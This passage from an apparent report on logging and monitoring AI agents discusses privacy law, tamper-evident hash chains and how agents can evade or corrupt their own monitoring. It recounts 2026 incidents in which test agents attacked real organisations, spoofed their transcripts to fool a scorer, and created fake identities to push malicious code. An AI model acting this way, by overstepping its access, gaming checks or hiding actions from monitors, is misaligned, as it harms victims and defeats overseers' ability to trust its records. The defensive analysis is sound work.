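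The GDPR also affects the dispute over the coding agent. An employer usually can't rely on an employee's consent, because she may not feel free to refuse. If it relies on its legitimate interests instead, she can object, and the employer must then show compelling grounds to continue. The head of security would struggle to justify logging every conversation in full when a log of commands would serve the purpose.

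The two laws can conflict less than they seem to, because the AI Act sets a minimum for which events are logged, while the GDPR limits how much personal data is kept. A recruitment agent's log could keep the time, the model's version, the applicant's reference number and the score for as long as the AI Act requires, and refer to the CV in the recruitment system instead of copying it. The shop would then have to keep that version of the CV for as long as it may need to explain the score.

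### Standards and the Singapore Consensus

Technical standards could settle some of the details that the AI Act leaves open. In 2025, ISO/IEC 24970, a planned international standard on logging for AI systems, reached the draft stage at which member countries vote. A company should check whether the final version has been published before designing a log around the draft.

In the United States, work on agents is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. A related NIST project deals with how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. As described in the second half of the Singapore Consensus, a report on managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), this work is mainly about identity and security. It would help supply the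 authority fields missing from OpenTelemetry's conventions, but it doesn't cover how much a deployer should log.

Bengio and colleagues want developers to build the logging features and give users a way to inspect what an agent did on their behalf. They say deployers should protect the log, make changes to it detectable, and use alerts from it to respond to incidents. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent, even across companies.

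The last duty is the hardest to apply. If the shop's agent passes a refund to an agent at the payment company, each company may coordinate its own half. Neither can make the other use its run identifiers, so they would have to agree on shared identifiers in their contract.

The idea of a view for users comes partly from OpenAI, which proposed a ledger of actions that users can check afterwards instead of approving every step. For the shop's customer, the ledger might show that the agent read her account at 14:02, refunded $40 at 14:03 and emailed her at 14:04. She would be in a good position to notice a refund for the wrong order. But the ledger shouldn't reveal which checks the refund passed, because a fraudster could use that information.

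Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, comprehensive and tamper-evident, meaning any later change would show. They cite the AI Act, principles from the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) and two Chinese documents. The passages they quote indicate general agreement on keeping logs, but none mentions tamper evidence. They also call their findings exploratory and say there is less agreement on agents than in more established areas. A log that meets one country's rules may therefore not meet another's.

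### Privacy and concentration of power

Chan and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposals for making agents more visible. The first is privacy. If people use agents for much of what they now do themselves, logs of the agents' activity will also record what those people do. Collecting these logs is easier than watching each person separately, because the activity of many users passes through a few deployers. A government or company could therefore use the logs for surveillance that would otherwise be impractical.

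The second objection is that monitoring agents could concentrate power. Some people run agents on rented computers, with no deployer to keep logs. Chan and colleagues consider asking the companies that rent out these computers to look for large deployments of agents, and asking tool owners to refuse agents that lack an approved identifier. But a handful of companies provide most of the computing power, so watching their customers would amount to watching much of society. And if banks and airlines accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to choose one of those deployers, even if it logged a great deal or its agent worked poorly in their language.

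They suggest several ways to reduce these risks. The first is to collect more data where the danger is greater, so tools that handle pathogens would be monitored more closely than tools that book restaurants, and business use more closely than personal use. This seems right, but somebody has to decide what is dangerous, and that person gains some of the power that the proposal is meant to limit.

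Another suggestion is to give the data to a trust, whose representatives decide on users' behalf who can see it. A trust would be more independent than the deployer, but one that held many companies' logs would be a more attractive target for thieves than any single company. It would be safer for the trust to control access while each company stored its own logs.

Chan and colleagues also suggest starting with voluntary standards. Free, open-source software could let people who run their own agents attach an identifier without going through a large deployer. They compare this to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that made it free and easy for websites to encrypt their traffic. They admit that voluntary standards won't reveal malicious users, who have no reason to take part, but the standards can show which measures work before a law makes them compulsory. A law could also let courts consider compliance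 when somebody sues over harm caused by an agent, rather than ban agents that don't comply.

Chan and colleagues' most practical suggestions are about access. They separate how detailed the information is from how much of it someone can see. An outsider might receive totals only, records without names, or records that identify people. The outsider might be allowed to read everything, run approved searches, or request particular records by giving a compelling reason. Chan and colleagues recommend granting the least access that serves a legitimate purpose, and suggest that an independent adjudicator could approve requests for identifiable records.

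Suppose a consumer protection agency suspects that the shop's agent refuses refunds more often to customers who write in poor English. The agency could begin with totals, such as the share of requests refused each month. If the totals looked unusual, it could ask for a sample of refused requests without names or account numbers. It would need identifiable records only to contact particular customers, and the adjudicator would decide whether to grant access to them. The shop would log each of the agency's searches so someone could later check whether the agency stayed within its limits.

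Removing names from the second set of records doesn't make them anonymous. A customer's message may mention her street, her employer or her illness, and the agency needs the wording of the messages to judge the English. Someone would have to edit out such details first, or the investigators would have to read the messages on the shop's premises. Chan and colleagues also accept that some oversight requires identities from the start. A US regulator of financial markets, for instance, collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so it can combine their accounts.

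The AI Act will let authorities demand logs from the provider of a high-risk system if they give reasons and the provider controls the logs. For other systems, investigators may depend on other laws or on the deployer's cooperation.

The policy should allow a hold, which suspends deletion for the relevant runs once an investigation begins. Without one, if the shop deletes customers' messages after 30 days and the agency requests access on day 25, most of the evidence could be gone before anyone rules on the request. Because a hold overrides the privacy ceiling, it should cover only the relevant runs, require the privacy officer's approval, and end when the investigation does.

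## Whether an agent can influence its own monitoring

The agent can cause the shop to lose records even if two people must approve every change to the logging policy. For example, if the harness keeps its log in a file on the same machine where the agent runs scripts, a script can delete or change the log, although the agent has no say over the policy.

### Four forms of influence

An agent can influence its own monitoring most directly if it has write access to the log or the logging settings. An agent asked to free up disk space could delete a folder of old logs, and one tidying a configuration file could remove the line that turns logging on.

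An agent writes much of the text that a monitor reads, including the tool arguments, any exposed reasoning and the closing message. Access controls can't prevent this, because the agent has to write this text to do its job. Outsiders also write some of what the monitor reads, such as the delivery notes on an order.

Dai and colleagues tested how well language models judge text written by agents. They gave three models the records of coding runs, asked what had gone wrong, and required a quotation for every claim. A fixed rule then identified who had written each quoted passage. By that rule, 69%, 41% and 48% of the three models' quotations came from a source other than the agent. The models estimated these shares at about 87%, 96% and 94%. A monitor may therefore treat an agent's account of a refund as confirmation that the refund was made.

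Asking the monitor whether a record is honest doesn't reliably solve this. When Dai and colleagues asked two of the models, one flagged all 14 records that contained an invented sentence, but also five of 13 honest ones. The other flagged 11 of the 14 false records and 11 of 14 honest ones, so its answers didn't help tell them apart. The shop would do better to have its monitor name the outside record that confirms each claim, and to use ordinary software to check that this record exists.

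An agent can also behave in ways that match no trigger. In the auditing test by Zhang, Yang and Xu, the rules missed the decisive action in five harmful runs that a full audit caught. The missed actions included a software upgrade and a final report. The agents can't have been avoiding the rules, because the runs took place before the rules existed. An agent that did know the rules might cause more of these misses.

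Finally, an agent may write the software that does the logging.

### Agents that write logging code

Companies use coding agents to build software, which can include the tools that other agents use. If a coding agent writes a shop's refund tool and omits the line of code that records failed refunds, those refunds will be missing from the tool's log until somebody notices.

Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, compared 4,550 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from coding agents with 3,276 from people, across 81 open-source projects. They searched the changes for log statements, the lines of code that write messages to a log. They studied logging in the software that agents produce, not records of the agents' own tool calls, so the results can't show whether agents hide what they do.

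In 45 of the 77 projects with logging changes (58.4%), agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. Where both groups changed logging, agents made about 30% more logging changes per 1,000 lines of code, mainly because their pull requests were smaller. In large pull requests, the two groups were almost equal. Agents largely followed human practice in logging errors, but they were less consistent in logging routine information, such as a message that an operation had finished. A refund tool with that weakness might record failed refunds more reliably than successful ones.

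Ouatiti and colleagues also checked whether agents followed instructions about logging. They could see a task description or a project's standing instructions for 1,308 agent pull requests, and only 61 of these (4.7%) had instructions about logging. The abstract reports that agents did not follow 67% of requests, but this figure matches only the 15 requests in task descriptions, of which agents followed five. With so few cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

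Results for standing instructions are harder to interpret. Agents followed three of 36 requests to add logging, but some may never have received the file containing the request. They complied with all ten requests to remove temporary debugging messages, but these requests came from a single project, and the agents may not have added any such messages. The agents used models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old, so current agents may do better.

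People made 72.5% of the later changes to agents' log statements, which is why the paper calls them "silent janitors". That figure doesn't show that agents' logging needs more repair than people's, because people also made 99.5% of the later changes to human-written log statements, and pull requests from both groups needed revision about equally often (77.2% for agents and 81.6% for people).

Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automatic checks instead of written instructions. Before releasing a new refund tool, the shop could run a test that produces one successful, one failed and one denied refund, and reject the tool unless all three appear in the log. The coding agent shouldn't be able to edit this test.

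### Accident, manipulation and the agent's own aim

A record can be missing because of a fault, because an outsider manipulated the agent, or because the agent itself acted to avoid oversight. The gap in the log may look the same in each case.

The best evidence is for agents influencing their own monitoring by accident. SWE-agent dropped rejected tool calls from its records with no attacker involved, and the study of pull requests shows that agents often fail to add the logging that people ask for.

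The evidence on manipulation by outsiders is less direct. Surapani and colleagues review experiments in which planted text made agents call tools or disclose data. Such text can also enter an agent's long-term memory and affect a later conversation, in which the agent treats it as trusted. An instruction to tamper with a log could arrive by either route, although this is an inference from attacks with other goals. Surapani and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls an agent could erase evidence of the attack. They also cite a call from NIST, the US standards institute, for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves.

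These studies offer less evidence that agents interfere with logs for aims of their own. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a classification of risks, defines "oversight disabling" as finding a monitoring or logging system and disabling, corrupting or degrading it before taking a restricted action. The definition is useful for designing tests, but it isn't evidence that agents do this. Zhang, Yang and Xu ran a compromised agent that presented a destructive command as routine maintenance, but they had assigned it that role. OpenAI's internal trial of a long-running model comes closer, since the model got around a restriction without being told to, but it doesn't show that the model tried to escape logging.

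An investigator can look for signs of why an agent's calls went unlogged. If a tool result contains an instruction to turn off logging and the agent then does so, the agent was probably manipulated. If the log lacks 1% of ordinary calls but 30% of calls that broke a rule, and no outside text explains the difference, it becomes more plausible that the agent meant to hide them. Even then, the rule-breaking calls may have had something else in common, such as unusually long arguments that crashed the logging software. The investigator could check this by repeating the runs with harmless calls of the same length.

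The shop can protect its log before it knows the cause, because a storage service that blocks deletions blocks both accidental and deliberate ones.

### Separating the agent from its log

The program that acts and the program that records should use different accounts. For example, the account of an agent that requests refunds shouldn't be able to change the log, and the recorder's account shouldn't be able to issue refunds. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the programs that kept the outside log had their own database accounts. Traffic could leave the agent's network only through the logging software, and no outside connection succeeded by another route in 84 runs.

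Approvals need the same separation. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a user's confirmation, and the mail gateway logged the delivery. But the separate server that issues approvals had a complete log with no approval for that recipient and attachment. This one email disproves the claim. To support it, the firm would need to match an approval to every such email that left the gateway.

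At the shop, a supervisor should therefore approve a large refund in a system that the agent can't write to, and that system should record the exact amount approved. A "supervisor approved" line in the agent's log shows only that the agent's software wrote it.

Agents should also be able to add records to the log without being able to read or change existing ones. Zhang, Yang and Xu describe an isolated store that works this way. Blocking changes protects the evidence, while blocking reads protects other customers' data and keeps the agent from learning which actions attracted attention. This design doesn't prevent false records, though, and Zhang, Yang and Xu note that a compromised agent may deliberately record misleading reasoning.

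The log should be stored on a machine that the agent can't reach, under a different administrator. Write-once storage adds protection because it prevents records from being changed or deleted before a set date. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for agent audit records, points out that an append-only log can reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust its operator if nobody else holds evidence. Separating the agent from the log won't stop the shop's own management from hiding a bad refund.

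Logging settings belong outside the folders the agent can edit. File permissions are enough to protect them if the agent has an ordinary account, but an agent with administrator rights could change those permissions. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, avoids this problem by keeping the policy and keys off the agent's machine.

Sequence numbers can reveal missing records. If the log contains records 101, 102 and 104, then 103 is missing. But if the last record disappears, it leaves no gap. A closing record with the total number of calls would reveal that loss, and so would a regular message with the latest sequence number.

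Whether a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering depends on which program assigns the numbers. If the log server numbers records as they arrive, a record that never arrives leaves no gap. If the harness numbers them, a lost record leaves a gap, but a harness that skips logging may skip the number too. The safest choice is a gateway that every refund must pass through. It can number each request before forwarding it, and the payment company can store the same number.

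### How a hash chain works

Separation makes a log harder to change, and a hash chain makes changes easier to detect. The log stores a hash with each record, and that hash covers both the record and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) joined to r_i)

Here r_i is the record, h_i is its hash, and H is the hash function. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. Suppose the agent reads an account, wrongly refunds $400 instead of $40, and emails the customer. With made-up hashes of four characters (a common real function, SHA-256, produces 64), the chain is:

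```
r1   read account 20817          h1 = H(h0 joined to r1) = 7a1c
r2   refund $400, order 5526     h2 = H(h1 joined to r2) = e93b
r3   email the customer          h3 = H(h2 joined to r3) = 52d0
```

To check the log, software starts from h_0, recalculates each hash and compares it with the stored one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working example that reports the position of the first mismatch. Now suppose somebody changes the refund in r2 to $40:

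| What the person changes | Stored hashes | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| r2 | 7a1c, e93b, 52d0 | Fails at r2, whose hash should now be 1f86 |
| r2 and h2 | 7a1c, 1f86, 52d0 | Fails at r3, whose hash depends on h2 |
| r2, h2 and h3 | 7a1c, 1f86, b47e | Passes |

In the last row, the person has rebuilt the rest of the chain, and the change can't be detected from the log alone. Rebuilding requires no secret, and a computer can recalculate millions of hashes in seconds. The shop can detect the change only if somebody else already holds the original final hash, 52d0, and compares it with the rebuilt one, b47e. So the shop has to store the latest hash somewhere the person can't change it.

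A lodged hash also makes deletions from the end of the log detectable. If somebody deletes r3, the first two records still form a valid chain, but it ends in e93b instead of the lodged hash, 52d0.

*aiAuthZ* includes a sequence number in each hash, and its check distinguishes missing numbers from altered records. Deleting an old record for privacy would break the chain, so each hash covers a digest (another hash) of the sensitive content instead of the content itself. The shop can then erase a customer's message after 30 days and still check the chain.

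### Where to lodge the latest hash

The shop could send its latest hash to write-once storage run by another administrator, to a public timestamping service, or to the payment company. The recipient can't reconstruct the records from the hash. Changes to records written after the last hash was sent can still go unnoticed, so sending hashes more often leaves fewer records at risk.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that stores hashes on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation controls. In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to present two versions of the history, with no false alarms. These results are expected from the mathematics, so the tests mainly show that the software works.

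The full system added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. For the large deployer with 400,000 tool calls a day, the extra data comes to about 0.2 GB a day, roughly as much as its Level 1 records. Lodging a hash for every batch of 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, so the deployer would pay about $9 a day and lodge a hash about every 22 seconds on average.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. A public blockchain is worth the trouble mainly when organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. The shop and the payment company could avoid needing a blockchain by exchanging their latest hashes every hour.

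These methods are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that seals the records of agent runs, traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta, who used them in 1991 to timestamp digital documents. In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey showed how to protect the records that a machine wrote before an attacker took it over. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach made large logs faster to check by arranging the hashes in a tree. An auditor can then confirm that one refund is among a day's 400,000 records using only about 19 other hashes, without recalculating the whole chain. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses similar trees across the internet.

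### What a hash chain cannot show

A hash chain protects the records that enter it, but it can't show that every call was recorded or that the records are true. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their system's goals for this reason. They also warn that once an attacker controls the machine, nobody can trust its new records. Lodged hashes protect only the records made before the attacker took control.

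Dai and colleagues used a coding harness called aider to demonstrate the problem. They added a hash chain to its log and then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them. They detected the falsification in all 28 runs when they compared the log with one kept outside the harness.

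False information can also reach an outside log. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a software test's result from fail to pass before it reached the model or the harness's log. The outside log of messages to the model recorded the same false result, but a separate log of the programs that had run showed that the test had failed. The program log revealed the alteration in all 11 runs that had a failed result to alter, and it raised no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

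The equivalent at the shop would be a harness that reports a failed refund as successful. The model would tell the customer that her money was on its way, and the harness's log and the provider's copy of the conversation would both record the refund as successful. Only the payment company's log would show that no money had moved.

### Letting the agent ask for more detail

Giving an agent some influence over its monitoring may be useful. Suppose a customer writes that an employee promised her a refund by phone. No rule matches this, but the agent's output may indicate that it can't verify the promise. If the agent has a tool for requesting more detailed logging, it can call that tool before issuing the refund, so that the log captures the whole decision.

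The agent should be able to raise the logging level but never lower it. A request for Level 1 would therefore have no effect on a refund that the shop already logs at Level 3. The shop can treat a request for a higher level as another trigger, with a logged reason and an expiry. Surapani and colleagues want a similar rule for permissions, but in the opposite direction, so that an agent's authority can only shrink as it passes to sub-agents.

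The cost depends on how often agents ask. Their requests would increase storage as any other trigger does, but having a model review the calls in those runs would cost more than storing them. In Zhang, Yang and Xu's test, which audited every action, each audit used about 5,900 tokens on average. At the hypothetical price of $3 per million tokens used earlier, auditing 2% of the large deployer's calls would cost about $140 a day, and auditing all of them would cost about $7,000.

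An outsider could exploit the tool by planting text that makes the agent ask for more detailed logging in every run. The extra records could fill the storage and hide one harmful run among thousands of harmless ones, and they would expose more customer data if somebody stole the log. Agent requests therefore need their own quota, like the other triggers, and the privacy ceiling must still apply. A request also should not automatically alert a human reviewer, because an attacker could then overwhelm the reviewers with requests.

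The shop can't rely on an agent to report its own problems. In the study by Ouatiti and colleagues, agents followed only 5 of 15 direct requests about logging, although adding log statements is a different task from recognising a doubtful refund. If the agent doesn't ask for more detail, the ordinary triggers should apply unchanged, so that it can't reduce scrutiny by staying silent.

The shop could test the idea on a mix of known harmful cases from the past and ordinary ones. Suppose the agent asks for more detail in 40% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 runs would produce 40 requests from harmful runs and about 2,000 from harmless ones. Extra logging for all of these runs would be worthwhile, but a person would need about 340 hours to read them at ten minutes each.

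### Whether to tell the agent the policy

An agent can follow a rule more easily if it knows the rule. If the shop tells the agent that refunds above $100 need approval, the agent can ask a supervisor immediately instead of promising $150 and having the harness block the refund. If the agent knows whether the shop keeps conversations, it can also answer truthfully when a customer asks.

A policy kept secret from an agent may not stay secret. The agent can learn about a limit from denied calls, and a coding agent may be able to read the harness's code or documentation. A policy that works only while the agent doesn't know about it could fail without warning.

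An agent that knows what triggers a review may fit its behaviour to those triggers, even without aiming to deceive anyone. Suppose a shop tells its agent that refunds between $90 and $100 receive extra review, which slows them down. A customer is owed $95, and the agent offers her $89 to finish the conversation quickly. The monitor records an ordinary refund, and the customer loses $6.

Customers may also persuade the agent to reveal whatever it knows. A fraudster who learns that extra review starts at $90 can ask for $85 each time. This is a good reason to keep exact thresholds out of the agent's context even if the shop fully trusts the agent.

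To test one form of disclosure, Dai and colleagues gave a model the full rules for comparing a harness's record with the outside log. They asked it to add a false entry to each of 50 records without being detected. The model found one gap in the rules, and 35 of its entries passed. The researchers closed the gap by changing one line, told the model about the change, and had it try 50 more times. None of those entries passed, but the stricter rule raised false alarms on two of 21 genuine records from one harness.

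This shows that a check against an independent log can still work when the model knows about it, at least for one model in one experiment. It also shows the value of having a model look for gaps before an attacker does. However, the researchers told the model to evade the rules, so the test measures its ability to evade them rather than its inclination. Rules that select actions by amount or wording may be easier to evade. Zhang, Yang and Xu leave attackers that know about the monitor to future work, so the detection rates they report may not hold for an agent that knows the rules.

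The shop can disclose the parts of the policy that the agent needs or that still work when the agent knows them. It can tell the agent that the shop logs every refund, that refunds above $100 need approval, that people review some conversations at random, and that the payment company keeps its own record. Knowing that the shop reviews 2% of runs doesn't help an agent predict which ones. The shop can keep the exact triggers for extra review confidential.

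The shop can decline to tell the agent which runs it reviews without falsely claiming that it reviews none. If it makes false statements about monitoring and the agent has access to evidence that they are false, the agent has less reason to rely on the shop's true statements, such as an assurance that a supervisor will see its request for help.

The shop could measure the effect of disclosure by running the same simulated conversations with two versions of the agent, one that knows the triggers and one that doesn't. If the informed version issues many more refunds just below a threshold, it is fitting its behaviour to the policy, and the shop should change the trigger or stop disclosing it.

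## What logs showed in the agent incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project.

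The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' agents have, so these cases are poor evidence of how often a shop's agent would misbehave. They are better evidence about logging, because the testers kept detailed records and still took days or months to discover what their agents had done.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. The company meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but agents reached the internet and used an internal server for software packages as a message board.

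METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, says that the company uses a language model to sort through its security signals, several of which together revealed the intrusion. Other models then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

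Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own machines. Zhang, Yang and Xu counted refusals as alarms in their auditing test, but a refusal doesn't help an investigator who already knows about the attack and needs to read the log. A deployer should therefore check in advance that it has a model that will read such logs.

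For its later timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, using their logs on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs. The first action came two days before the break-in, so the logs probably include preparations that Hugging Face's own servers could not have recorded.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it knew a lot about what the attacker had done but not which model was behind it. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

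The two companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service, and it warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. An agent identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues proposed might have revealed the connection sooner, but only if the outside services that relayed the agents' requests had kept it intact.

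### Warnings before the break-in

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier:

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued in June |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
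| 5 July | The package server had failed, and monitoring raised an alert | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuilt the server |
| 7 July | | Security tests resumed |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual identity-related requests linked to the package server's access roles | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. More detailed logging would not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the responders had already linked the scanning to the test and knew about the message board. OpenAI says that when the server was rebuilt in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents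 did not learn about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

The response on 19 July was also slow by OpenAI's new 30-minute standard for pausing an activity. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's storage services.

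On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the compromised server's storage before building a new server, which helped investigators later. A company that wipes a compromised machine to restore service quickly may destroy the only record of what happened on it.

After the incident, OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning and actions from millions of training and evaluation runs, which nobody had previously read for this purpose. In training runs that contributed to the main model behind the attack, cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common. The training process had sometimes rewarded this behaviour.

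OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, and a replay of a known attack doesn't show how many false alarms the system would have raised on other days. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June people investigated an alert from the same test and let the test continue.

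### What METR could reconstruct

METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. One of their two main sources was a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board. Many were fragments, and all the entries together made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and full reasoning. The transcripts were at Level 4 on the scale used here.

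METR could use the agents' reasoning to explain more fully why they attacked. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

According to METR, the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group. METR also concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

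A record of actions alone would show agents searching Hugging Face for material about their test, which fits either motive. The agents' logged reasoning doesn't prove their motive, as explained earlier, but it is more credible than an excuse would be because it made them look worse and many agents gave similar explanations.

METR also tested how complete its records were, using the comparison of two logs described earlier. It took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts contained slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true share could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

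Some activity is missing because resetting the agents' environments erased the most recent part of their transcripts. Some transcripts also appeared to end early. Agents also communicated outside the main board, although OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of their unauthorized messages on the package server.

The transcripts contained every step of an agent's reasoning but no timestamps for individual actions, which belong at Level 1. They gave only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps in the time available. METR worked out approximate ones itself and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. When hundreds of agents act at once, an investigator needs these timestamps to establish which agent discovered something and which ones copied it.

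### Agents that altered their own transcripts

The agents incorrectly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. At least 20% of those in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. Some developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

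All the cases of tampering METR found were small tests that were easy to recognise. In one, the transcript contained a command to print the word "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". METR couldn't rule out subtler changes, and its automated search missed some cases that the team found by other means.

This is more direct evidence than the experiments in the previous section that agents will interfere with records for their own purposes. But in the cases METR examined, the agents were trying to fool only the automatic scorer, not human investigators, and they made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning.

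OpenAI reported that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false output in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless OpenAI and METR are describing different logs or runs. A separate record of the commands the machine executed would help settle the question, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiment with falsified test results.

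Agents may also have changed the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the machines it ran on. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the board significantly, since it saw only failed attempts to edit or delete messages. But METR's transcripts stop on 13 July, so it could not check what the agents did on the 19th.

### The cost of reading the transcripts

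Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR used AI agents to read most of them. METR estimates that this took about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the total also includes work on the messages and repeated analyses.

The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which METR could only partly check by hand. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. When one of those agents proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, a reading agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

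METR found no case in which its reading agents lied, but it isn't confident it would have noticed. Using another developer's model would reduce this risk, as long as OpenAI was willing to share its transcripts with that developer.

### Anthropic's unread transcripts

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated to April, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly 12 to 16 weeks.

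In the tests, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

In the first incident, four runs attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

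The transcripts already contained evidence of the problem. In all four runs of the first incident, the model's reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but the attack continued. In the second, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that everything was simulated. Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

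Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and had reached two of them by the time it published its account. Neither of those two had detected the activity.

The three incidents involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read a random 2% of the runs, it would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one of the six. Searching every run for signs of internet access was much more effective, but the idea of doing so became obvious only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's description of its review as proactive is fair in that no victim had complained, but another company's incident prompted the review.

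It would probably have helped if the software had also tested the internet connection at the start of each run and logged the result. The result would have contradicted Claude's instructions from the first run onwards, and a fixed rule could have detected the contradiction without using a model.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs of seven models on two simulated computer networks. AISI had knowingly given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

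That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although some of the agent's actions had limited effects outside the test.

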